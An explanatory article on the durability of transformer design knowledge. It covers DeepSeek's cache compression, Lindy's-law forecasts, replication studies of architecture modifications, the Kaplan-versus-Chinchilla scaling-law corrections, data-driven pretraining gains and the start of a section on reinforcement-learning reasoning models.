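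DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers. Each entry holds 512 4-bit numbers, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and a key for searching the entries adds 68 bytes. Four of the 40 layers create entries: one creates an entry for every token, and the other three create one for every two tokens. That makes 2.5 entries per token, or 890 bytes, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. At 131,072 tokens the total is about 0.1 GiB, not counting a small store for the most recent tokens.

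### One stable design or a name?

According to DeepSeek's report on V4, the model retains the transformer architecture but uses a new form of attention, new connections between blocks and a different optimiser from V3's. DeepSeek kept V3's method of predicting extra tokens during pretraining, on the grounds that V3 had validated it. In V4.1, DeepSeek removed that method from pretraining and replaced V4's form of attention. DeepSeek's models have long differed from the 2017 specification, so they are transformers only in a broader sense of the term.

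The name "transformer" still describes a shared design, though. All the models in the table alternate attention with a network that treats each token separately, add each block's output to its input, and process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Their attention layers still use the 2017 softmax of scaled dot products, even where they apply it to fewer tokens. Builders have been able to replace parts gradually because a block takes in a list of numbers for each token and returns one of the same length, so they can redesign the inside of a block without changing the rest of the model. Stockfish's developers benefited from a similar division when they replaced the evaluation and kept the search.

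The division is less clean in a transformer. Zhipu's trouble with latent attention came from the optimiser, which is outside the network. DeepSeek's layers now depend on entries made by other layers. Trained weights fit a new design even less well than ideas do. The compatible core that Solar Open 2 took from its predecessor supplied only about 2.3 per cent of the new model's parameters.

The transformer's basic framework has stayed stable for nine years, while builders have repeatedly changed its particular settings. Its age is therefore good evidence that knowledge of the framework lasts, but poor evidence that knowledge of those settings does.

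### What an engineer of 2018 would have to relearn

An engineer who had mastered the 2017 paper would understand the attention formula in a 2026 report. They would also recognize splitting words into common fragments and raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. But much of the paper's practical advice would be out of date.

Some of the 2017 method addressed a problem that has largely gone, the risk that a model would memorise sentences it saw repeatedly. The smaller 2017 model trained for 100,000 steps on about 25,000 source tokens each, or 2.5 billion in all, drawn from 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. That is more than 500 tokens per sentence, so the model saw each sentence many times. To limit memorisation, Vaswani and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off a tenth of the numbers at certain points in the network. Mellum 2 trained on 10.6 trillion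 tokens, and JetBrains repeated no dataset more than four times. Its engineers put their effort into deciding which data to repeat and when to introduce it.

The engineer's sense of what is expensive would also be wrong. In 2017, attention was cheaper than recurrence when a sentence had fewer tokens than the network's width, which was usually true in translation. For a standard layer of width d, the work of comparing one token with n others, relative to the work of multiplying by the layer's weights, is about

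n / 6d

For GPT-3, with a context length of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that is 3 per cent. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a design study for an open model, accordingly concluded that restricting attention saves a negligible amount of computation in models above 100 billion parameters. At 131,072 tokens and the same width, the formula gives 178 per cent. DeepSeek's V4 report calls attention the dominant computational bottleneck at extreme lengths. The attention formula stayed the same, but the 2022 advice, correct when it was given, became misleading within four years because people started to give models much longer texts.

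A recipe can also become outdated when hardware changes. Zhipu found that DeepSeek-V3's number of attention heads suited the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used but not other chips, so it cut the number by a third and made each head larger. An engineer from 2018 would also need to learn to train one model across thousands of chips. The 2017 team used a single machine with eight, while Poolside trained the larger Laguna model on 6,144.

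The engineer's experimental habits would carry over better. Vaswani and colleagues had compared learned position encodings with fixed sinusoidal ones and found almost no difference. Poolside worked the same way on a larger scale after training the first of its two models. It revisited its choices, including some it had made "implicitly rather than deliberately", and tested alternatives on a small stand-in model. It then changed the attention, the learning-rate schedule, the scaling of the experts' output and the number of layers without experts. Its data pipelines, training software and tests carried over, and the second model took five weeks from the start of training to release.

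Poolside also measured how the best learning rate depends on size. It tried six rates on each of four small models with five amounts of data, and fitted

η ∝ N^(−0.46) D^(−0.27)

where N is the number of parameters in use per token and D the number of training tokens. The exponent for N is close to the −0.5 in the K2 Team's rule. Two teams with different models and data arrived at nearly the same relation, which makes it more likely to be a fact about large transformers in general than an accident of one recipe.

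### Estimating the transformer's future from its age

Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander applied to the transformer in Astral Codex Ten, follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose that a period between two advances lasts T years in total, that t of them have passed, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The period lasts more than s further years only if t/T is below t/(t + s), so the chance that it ends within s years is

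P = s / (t + s)

For the transformer, t is 9, which gives a 25 per cent chance of replacement within the next three years, matching Alexander's figure, and a 50 per cent chance within the next nine. There is a 10 per cent chance that the wait exceeds 81 years.

Alexander applies the rule to the transformer and to deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, which took off around 2010. He could have chosen other landmarks from his list.

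| Latest advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at the time of use (2024) | 2 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 1.3 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 |

Each row concerns an advance of a different size, so the rows don't contradict one another. But using the rule requires deciding which row a successor system belongs in, and there is no agreed measure of size. A model that keeps learning after release could be as big a change as the transformer or only as big as the reasoning models of 2024. The choice of row affects the answer much more than the exact starting date does. Counting from 2014, when translation researchers first added attention to recurrent networks,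 gives 20 per cent, and counting from GPT-3 gives 33 per cent.

A different method has the same difficulty. If advances arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−3r), where r is the average number per year. Alexander lists three advances in the 16 years after 2010, which gives a chance of 43 per cent. If only the transformer was large enough to count, the chance is 17 per cent.

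The rule also did rather badly on the transformer's past. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule implied a 1 in 9 chance that no equally large advance would come by 2026. By Alexander's reckoning, none has. But a single case can't refute a 1 in 9 probability, and the test is biased, since people ask about the transformer because it lasted.

Alexander expects the next advance sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will add to their work. But he also argues that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still produces results, which would slow adoption. He thinks such a delay would matter little for overall progress, since language models would be improving in the meantime. The delay would, however, keep builders' knowledge useful for longer.

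The 25 per cent is not the chance that the transformer disappears, because an advance can leave the transformer in place. Builders made the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 by training transformers differently. A builder's recipe can also become obsolete without any advance that would belong on Alexander's list. For example, the hybrid attention that DeepSeek designed for V4 lasted one generation.

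## Controlled tests of which architecture findings transfer

Builders who replaced parts of the transformer chose from many more published ideas than they used. The paper that introduces an idea usually reports a gain, but the inventors measured it in their own code, on a model they knew well. Teams at Google and Tencent have tested how many of these gains reappear when other people build the same changes into a different model.

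### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, yet the most widely used models had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 variants inside Google's code for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They kept the training settings the same for nearly all the variants and matched all but a few to a 223-million-parameter baseline in either parameters or computation. They pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens and tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained separate versions to translate. Five shorter runs of each variant showed how much the loss varied by chance.

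Most of the variants were no better than the baseline. Gating the feed-forward network lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and a simpler form of normalisation also helped. Several of the other successful changes made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had developed them in the same codebase. The team therefore suspected that a gain can depend on details of the implementation. They asked the creators of 12 modifications to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

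That suspicion turned out to be wrong for mixtures of experts. They were among the changes developed in Google's codebase, but builders at DeepSeek, JetBrains and other companies now rely on them too. Even so, a test in one codebase could not have shown that the gain would carry over to others.

### Newer modifications at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with mostly newer ideas. They tested 19 modifications; their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. Ten change attention, three the feed-forward network, two the normalisation and four the connections between layers. The team picked them to cover those categories, so the share that failed does not estimate the failure rate of published ideas in general.

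Every model in the main comparison had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimiser and learning rate. The baseline already had gating and the simpler normalisation, two of the 2021 successes, so new ideas had to improve on a stronger model. The main measure was average accuracy across 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

Two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores, partly because they start from different random weights. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation 0.21 points, which served as the noise floor. They expressed every other result as

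z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21

In a single test, a z above 2 or below −2 would be significant. But if all 19 modifications were useless, there would be a 62 per cent chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5 per cent level. The team therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

Before the correction, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. After the correction, two were still better and five still worse. The team then trained some of the designs at 3 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy relative to the baseline of the same size.

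| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention ignores tokens with below-average weight | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward network | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Rescales queries and keys, and uses a different gate | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Hyper-connections (reduced version) | Adds a second path between layers | −2.0 | Training failed |
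| AttnRes | Each layer takes a learned mix of earlier layers' outputs | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores by the length of the text | −6.2 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Gives each token a weight independently of the others | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Only the gains from Softpick and HybridNorm remained after the correction. HybridNorm then failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. It puts one of the two normalisations back where the 2017 transformer had it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to this placement, which is known to make the size of the signals harder to control as layers are added. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

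The count of two survivors may be too high. The z-score treats the noise floor as exact, though it comes from only three runs. A t-test, which allows for that uncertainty, gives HybridNorm's single run at the smaller size a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Softpick had three runs, and the team's own t-test gives it a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 when corrected by multiplying by 19. The largest failures are far too big for noise to explain.

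At 3 billion parameters, however, the team trained seven promising designs to completion, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best was QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had shown no significant improvement at 1.2 billion. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they are. But the smaller test may also have missed real gains from modifications that did not reach significance.

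Both studies compared GeGLU and SwiGLU, two versions of the gated feed-forward network. Narang and colleagues measured final losses of 1.792 for GeGLU and 1.789 for SwiGLU. Tencent's researchers also found no measurable difference when they swapped one for the other in a model five times as large with a different layout.

### Loss and usefulness can come apart

Sigmoid attention drops softmax's requirement that the weights add up to 1, so tokens no longer compete for attention. Its loss on held-out text was only 2.4 per cent higher than the baseline's (2.55 against 2.49), but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues think the model can't concentrate on a single earlier word without that competition. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42 per cent to almost zero.

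Their explanation may be incomplete. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests, but even combined with the collapse on the last-word test, these would lower the average by at most 11 points. A mismatch in text length could also have contributed. Sigmoid attention divides every weight by the length of the text, and the models trained only on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while test questions vary in length. SSMax's formula also includes the text length, and it too came within about 3 per cent of the baseline's loss but scored 6 points lower.

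Whatever the cause, a builder who looked only at the loss would have missed the damage. Builders often choose settings by loss alone, as the K2 Team did when it decided how many tokens to process per step. That is reasonable for a setting that doesn't change the design, but riskier for a change to attention, and Zhao and colleagues recommend testing such changes on tasks as well. When changes to the connections between layers failed, the loss did show it. With AttnRes, it ended 13 per cent above the baseline.

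### The objection that nobody tuned the variants

Both studies gave the modified models settings that suited ordinary transformers. In Tencent's study, for example, LayerScale lost 0.9 points. LayerScale multiplies each block's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, and the team suspects it may have learned too slowly under the shared settings. LayerScale's inventors had tuned their settings together with that starting value.

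Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change shouldn't need careful tuning, and that if settings were the problem, more of the variants would have happened to suit the ones used. They also tried tuning one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried did better than their first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each variant separately would bring back the unfairness they wanted to remove, since results would depend on how much effort each variant received.

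These replies defend the studies as fair comparisons, but one unsuccessful attempt at tuning is weak evidence about other designs. Zhipu's latent attention, for example, came close to matching grouped-query attention only after a change to the optimiser. Tests with a fixed recipe show whether a builder can expect a gain from putting a part into an existing model, but not whether a model designed around that part would be better, which is usually the more important question for a successor system.

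### Hyper-connections with and without their builders' recipe

Hyper-connections are the parallel, mixed streams that DeepSeek now uses between a transformer's blocks. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent tested a reduced version. Their shared code didn't give modifications access to a block's input, so they left out the mixing and used a second stream that kept a running average of the blocks' outputs. This version lost 2 points at the smaller model size, and training broke down at step 18,300 at the larger size.

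Most of the benefit comes from the mixing. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek measured the parts separately in *mHC*. The complete design lowered the loss by 0.027, and mixing alone lowered it by 0.022. In a model with 27 billion parameters, full hyper-connections beat DeepSeek's baseline on all eight benchmarks tested and raised the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 43.8 to 48.9.

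They were also unstable, and the loss jumped near step 12,000. Each layer multiplies the streams by another matrix, so small amplifications compound. For example, a signal that grows by 14 per cent at each of 60 steps ends up about 2,600 times larger. Xie and colleagues measured peak amplification of about 3,000 times. Constraining the matrices, as DeepSeek later did for V4, reduced the peak to about 1.6. The constrained version kept the gains and beat the original on seven of the eight benchmarks.

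Limiting the extra training time took engineering skill. The wider path requires moving more data in and out of a chip's memory, so the team wrote special low-level programs, recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and changed how chips overlap calculation with communication. With these changes, the constrained design added 6.7 per cent to training time. Others have since tried to improve on it. *KromHC* (2026) lists the need for special programs as one of the design's drawbacks, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the network can express.

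Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek-V3 already used hyper-connections, but *DeepSeek-V4* lists them among the changes from V3. DeepSeek adopted hyper-connections in its main models only after it had added the constraint and the engineering. The finding carried over from its inventors to another laboratory, but that laboratory had to develop much of the method itself. The trial at Tencent shows that a stripped-down version fails in an ordinary small transformer, but it is poor evidence against the full design.

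### Gains that depend on scale

A comparison at one or two sizes can also mislead because the value of a change may depend on the amount of computation. Researchers usually express that value as a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times less computation a new method needs to match the old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT that they have since revised, turn this single number into a function. If the old method reaches some loss with computation C, and the new method reaches the same loss with

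C / f(C)

then f(C) is the gain at C. A method that always halves the computation has f(C) = 2 everywhere. For other methods, f rises or falls as C grows.

The team applied this to the transformer and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common in language modelling before it. They trained both at a range of sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each design, which partly meets the objection to the studies at Google and Tencent. In both cases the loss followed a power law:

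L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that they assume no model can remove, and C counts the arithmetic operations in training. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal, with the team's values for A, gives approximately

f(C) = 0.00024 × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

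At the highest loss the team compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. For the amounts of computation that builders used in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77 times, which appears to lie beyond the range they tested. Extending the curves to 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives 352 times. The 352 figure is for an early-style transformer trained under an older rule for dividing computation between parameters and data, so it isn't quite comparable with the other three.

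Later changes to the transformer's parts, tested one at a time in a small model, each reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. Rotary position encoding gave 1.44 and gating 1.17. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate gains suggests that the modern transformer should need 3.55 times less computation than the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. An old part does worse in a modern model because the other parts no longer suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates the value of the newer version.

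The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Because the exponents are so similar, the newer components' advantage less than doubles over a millionfold increase in computation. Over the same range, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows nearly fiftyfold.

These results also mean that some of what looks like growing knowledge may come from training an existing architecture with more computation. If builders trained the same kind of transformer with more computation every year and invented nothing, the efficiency of their methods would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

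These estimates are uncertain. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and both trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about a million times the computation of the first comparison. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 from all the changes they consider, but shifting the gap between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25 per cent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve stays fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. The team cites earlier estimates of the transformer's advantage at around 2017 levels, which range from 20 to 60 and support a large gain but not the precise figure of 352. The study covers methods only up to 2023, and the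 team thinks that newer ones, including reinforcement learning, may also have effects that depend on scale.

### What a first test can miss

On the same curves, the LSTM and the transformer perform equally well at roughly 10¹³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation used in the smallest comparison. This too is an extrapolation, but if it is right, a builder who tested both with that much computation would have seen no reason to switch to the transformer.

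A successor could look worse than that at first. A design's advantage might grow at the transformer's rate, but the design might only match today's models at 10²⁰ operations. It would then need about 13 times as much computation to match a current model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, but less than a third as much to match one trained with 10²². A laboratory that first tried the design at small scale would probably abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale and better at large scale.

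Builders can reduce this risk by testing at several sizes and comparing how fast the loss falls, which is the scaling method they already use. But a small error in the slope leads to a large error in a long extrapolation. Small trials can also be wrong in the other direction, as HybridNorm's were.

Builders sometimes dismiss a proposed successor because their laboratory has already tried something like it. How much that trial should count depends on its size, whether anyone tuned the design, and whether the team built all of it. Outsiders usually can't find this out, because closed laboratories publish few of their failures. Without those details, a failed trial is good evidence that the idea won't improve a current model as a drop-in part, but much weaker evidence that a system built around the idea would fail.

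## Scaling laws: a method that outlived its first numbers

Testing a design at several sizes only helps if builders can predict how it will perform at sizes they haven't tried. To do this they use scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its parameters, data and computation. The first widely used laws led builders to make poor choices for about two years, until other builders found the mistake using much the same method.

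### How builders fit a scaling law

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data was plentiful, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N as a power law:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, whatever the starting size. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, so builders can draw a line through the results of small runs and extend it to larger ones.

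A builder with a fixed budget also has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Training on D tokens takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is

C ≈ 6ND

To find the best division, builders can train models of several sizes with the same compute budget C. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. Repeating this for several budgets shows that the best size roughly follows another power law, N ∝ C^a. The best amount of data then grows as C^(1−a).

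Kaplan and colleagues used a different analysis and estimated that a was 0.73. They concluded that extra computation should go mainly into larger models, with only a modest increase in data.

### Chinchilla reverses the advice

Many builders did roughly that. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They estimated *a* in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means parameters and data should grow about equally.

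The disagreement becomes large over a long extrapolation. Suppose a builder has a good 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens and gets 1,000 times more computation.

| | Kaplan (a = 0.73) | Chinchilla (a = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 155 times | 32 times |
| Growth in data | 6.5 times | 32 times |
| New model | 155 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| New training data | 129 billion tokens | 632 billion tokens |
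| Tokens per parameter | 0.8 | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version on a large run. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that the same amount of computation would produce a better model if it had 40 to 70 billion parameters and more training data, so they trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla also used a newer version of the optimiser, so the change in model size and data may not account for the whole gap.

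### Why the first exponent was too high

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's error and then removed its causes one at a time. The table shows their results on one of two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
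| Learning rate falls over the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with optimiser settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left the output layer out of their count of computation, understating it by about 10 per cent for the larger models in the study and about 90 per cent for the smallest. They had also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the best training run for some small models. They processed half a million tokens per step, so a small model took only a few hundred steps. All three choices distorted the small models' results most, which changed the line's slope.

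Hoffmann and colleagues had corrected the number without knowing why it was wrong. They had attributed the error to the learning rate decay schedule, which turned out to matter little.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the blame on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, because this produced "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Pearce and Song estimate the total number of parameters as

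N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up 83 per cent of a model with a million other parameters but only 5 per cent of one with a billion. When Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's law, counted parameters in Kaplan's way and fitted a line over Kaplan's range of sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Kaplan's line was therefore a fair description of small models, and it failed when builders extended it. Porian and colleagues attribute more of the error to training settings, but both studies support an exponent near 0.5.

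### Errors in the correction

The third of Hoffmann's three estimates came from a formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla with 20. Its margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

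Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged errors where it should have added them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two estimates. A further refit in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts a at 0.51.

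Under the corrected formula, the larger model in the example above, which follows Kaplan's advice, would reach a loss of 2.06 and the balanced one 2.03. Although this difference is small, a balanced model could reach 2.06 with about 2.3 times less computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7 times for 2023 levels of computation.

Builders are still correcting the procedure. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, studied the common practice of fitting a parabola to each valley of losses. Real valleys are usually lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly wrong. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the practice overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent, compared with fitting the whole formula. This would waste only 6.5 per cent of the training budget, because the valley is shallow near the bottom. Builders can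 therefore get good results from a rough estimate of the best size, though Kaplan's exponent was too inaccurate even for that.

### The GPT-4 prediction

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described its most public test of the method. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team predicted its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. They fitted

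L(C) = aC^b + c

to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was very accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training computation.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, measured by the share of HumanEval problems it would solve. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

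Abilities are harder to predict than loss, partly because of how tests score them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the closest wrong option 0.15. If training raises these to 0.3 and 0.35, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model now chooses the wrong one. A builder who can predict a successor's loss may therefore still know little about what it will do.

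### Training past the Chinchilla point

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would need about 3.65 trillion tokens to match its loss, which takes 30 per cent more training computation. Processing a token for users takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model needs half as much computation for each one, and the savings offset the extra training computation after roughly 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

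Builders of small models have gone much further. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, surveyed 257 models and found that the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, 52 times Chinchilla's ratio. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives a further reason for this: cheaper models can generate more attempts at each problem for the same money.

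Builders' practice with their largest models is less clear. Czech and colleagues believe these are still often close to the Chinchilla ratio, while others put frontier models far beyond it, and closed laboratories don't publish the figures. The ratio is also ambiguous for a mixture of experts. The largest K2 model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter if all its parameters are counted, but about 660 if only those it uses for each token are counted. Even a ratio that is correct for dense transformers must therefore be redefined after a fairly ordinary change of architecture.

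### When fresh text runs out

Chinchilla's formula also assumes that the model sees each token once. When good text is scarce, builders repeat it, and they often estimate its value with a law that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023:

D_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes through them, and R* controls how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U. These values are close to the 2023 experimental results as summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which reports that about four passes do almost no harm and that the gains end at around 40.

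The law fails in other conditions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens and found that too many passes over the data raised the loss, which the formula doesn't allow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula that does allow this and tests it on four kinds of network, only one of which is a transformer.

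### Data as the main source of pretraining gains

Better text can also make training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the gains from better data with the gains from better model recipes. They trained models using different combinations of public recipes, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and public text collections, both dating from 2019 to 2025. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The newest data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe by a factor of 3.7.

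Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But multiplying the two savings in computation would give a factor of 44, whereas the yearly rate they measured for both changes together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. In these tests, a builder who already had the best data gained little more from the best recipe.

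The experiment probably understates what model research contributed. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as many. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models mattered because they made larger runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, and these changes don't help a run that would have succeeded anyway. Strict filtering may also help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code and patents, scored worse than models trained on the older web text it was meant to improve on, perhaps because the tests consist of ordinary English prose. The study also leaves out synthetic data and RL, which Patel and Han credit with much of the progress since 2024.

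Even with these reservations, the result raises the value of knowing how to extract, filter and mix text. This knowledge seems to depend less on the architecture than most recipe knowledge does, since the newer text collections generally helped both old and new model recipes. But all of those recipes were for transformers that learned to predict the next token. The best filter probably also changes with model size, because a large model may learn more from a huge, uneven collection than from many passes over a small, clean one.

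### What survived the change of numbers

Kaplan's exponent was wrong, and many builders no longer have the goal that Chinchilla's ratio was calculated for. But builders still fit a curve to small runs and extend it to larger ones, and they used this method to find the error in Kaplan's exponent. Some of Kaplan's more general claims also held, including that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale.

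Some evidence suggests that the procedure also works for altered architectures. Huang and colleagues studied a transformer that feeds each token's final internal state into the input for the next token. They fitted one law to this design and to an ordinary transformer, using models of 60 to 271 million parameters. The law predicted the losses of both designs at 778 million parameters to within 0.3 per cent, and the gap between them to within 0.05 per cent. But the extrapolation was short and the change to the architecture was mild. For RL, builders fit S-shaped curves instead of power laws, so the form of the curve can also change with the training method.

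The episode also shows that agreement among builders can be weak evidence that an approach is right, because they may not have reached it independently. In 2021 several leading laboratories were training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens, but many had followed the same study or copied GPT-3, and few had measured the best split between model size and training data themselves.

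## Reasoning models: the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning

The scaling laws changed how builders divided a training budget, but the models they described still learned by predicting text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and builders train them with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This shift in training is the only large change of method since 2020 with a long enough record to judge whether builders' knowledge carried over.

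### How the training works

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of such training. It describes two models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1, the version for general use, also went through several rounds of training on written examples.

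Each training step for R1-Zero began with 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and these differed because it picks tokens partly at random. A simple program scored the answers. For mathematics, it gave 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 if not. For code, it ran a set of tests. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for marking off its working from its answer, but nothing scored the working itself. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check whether a proof is correct.

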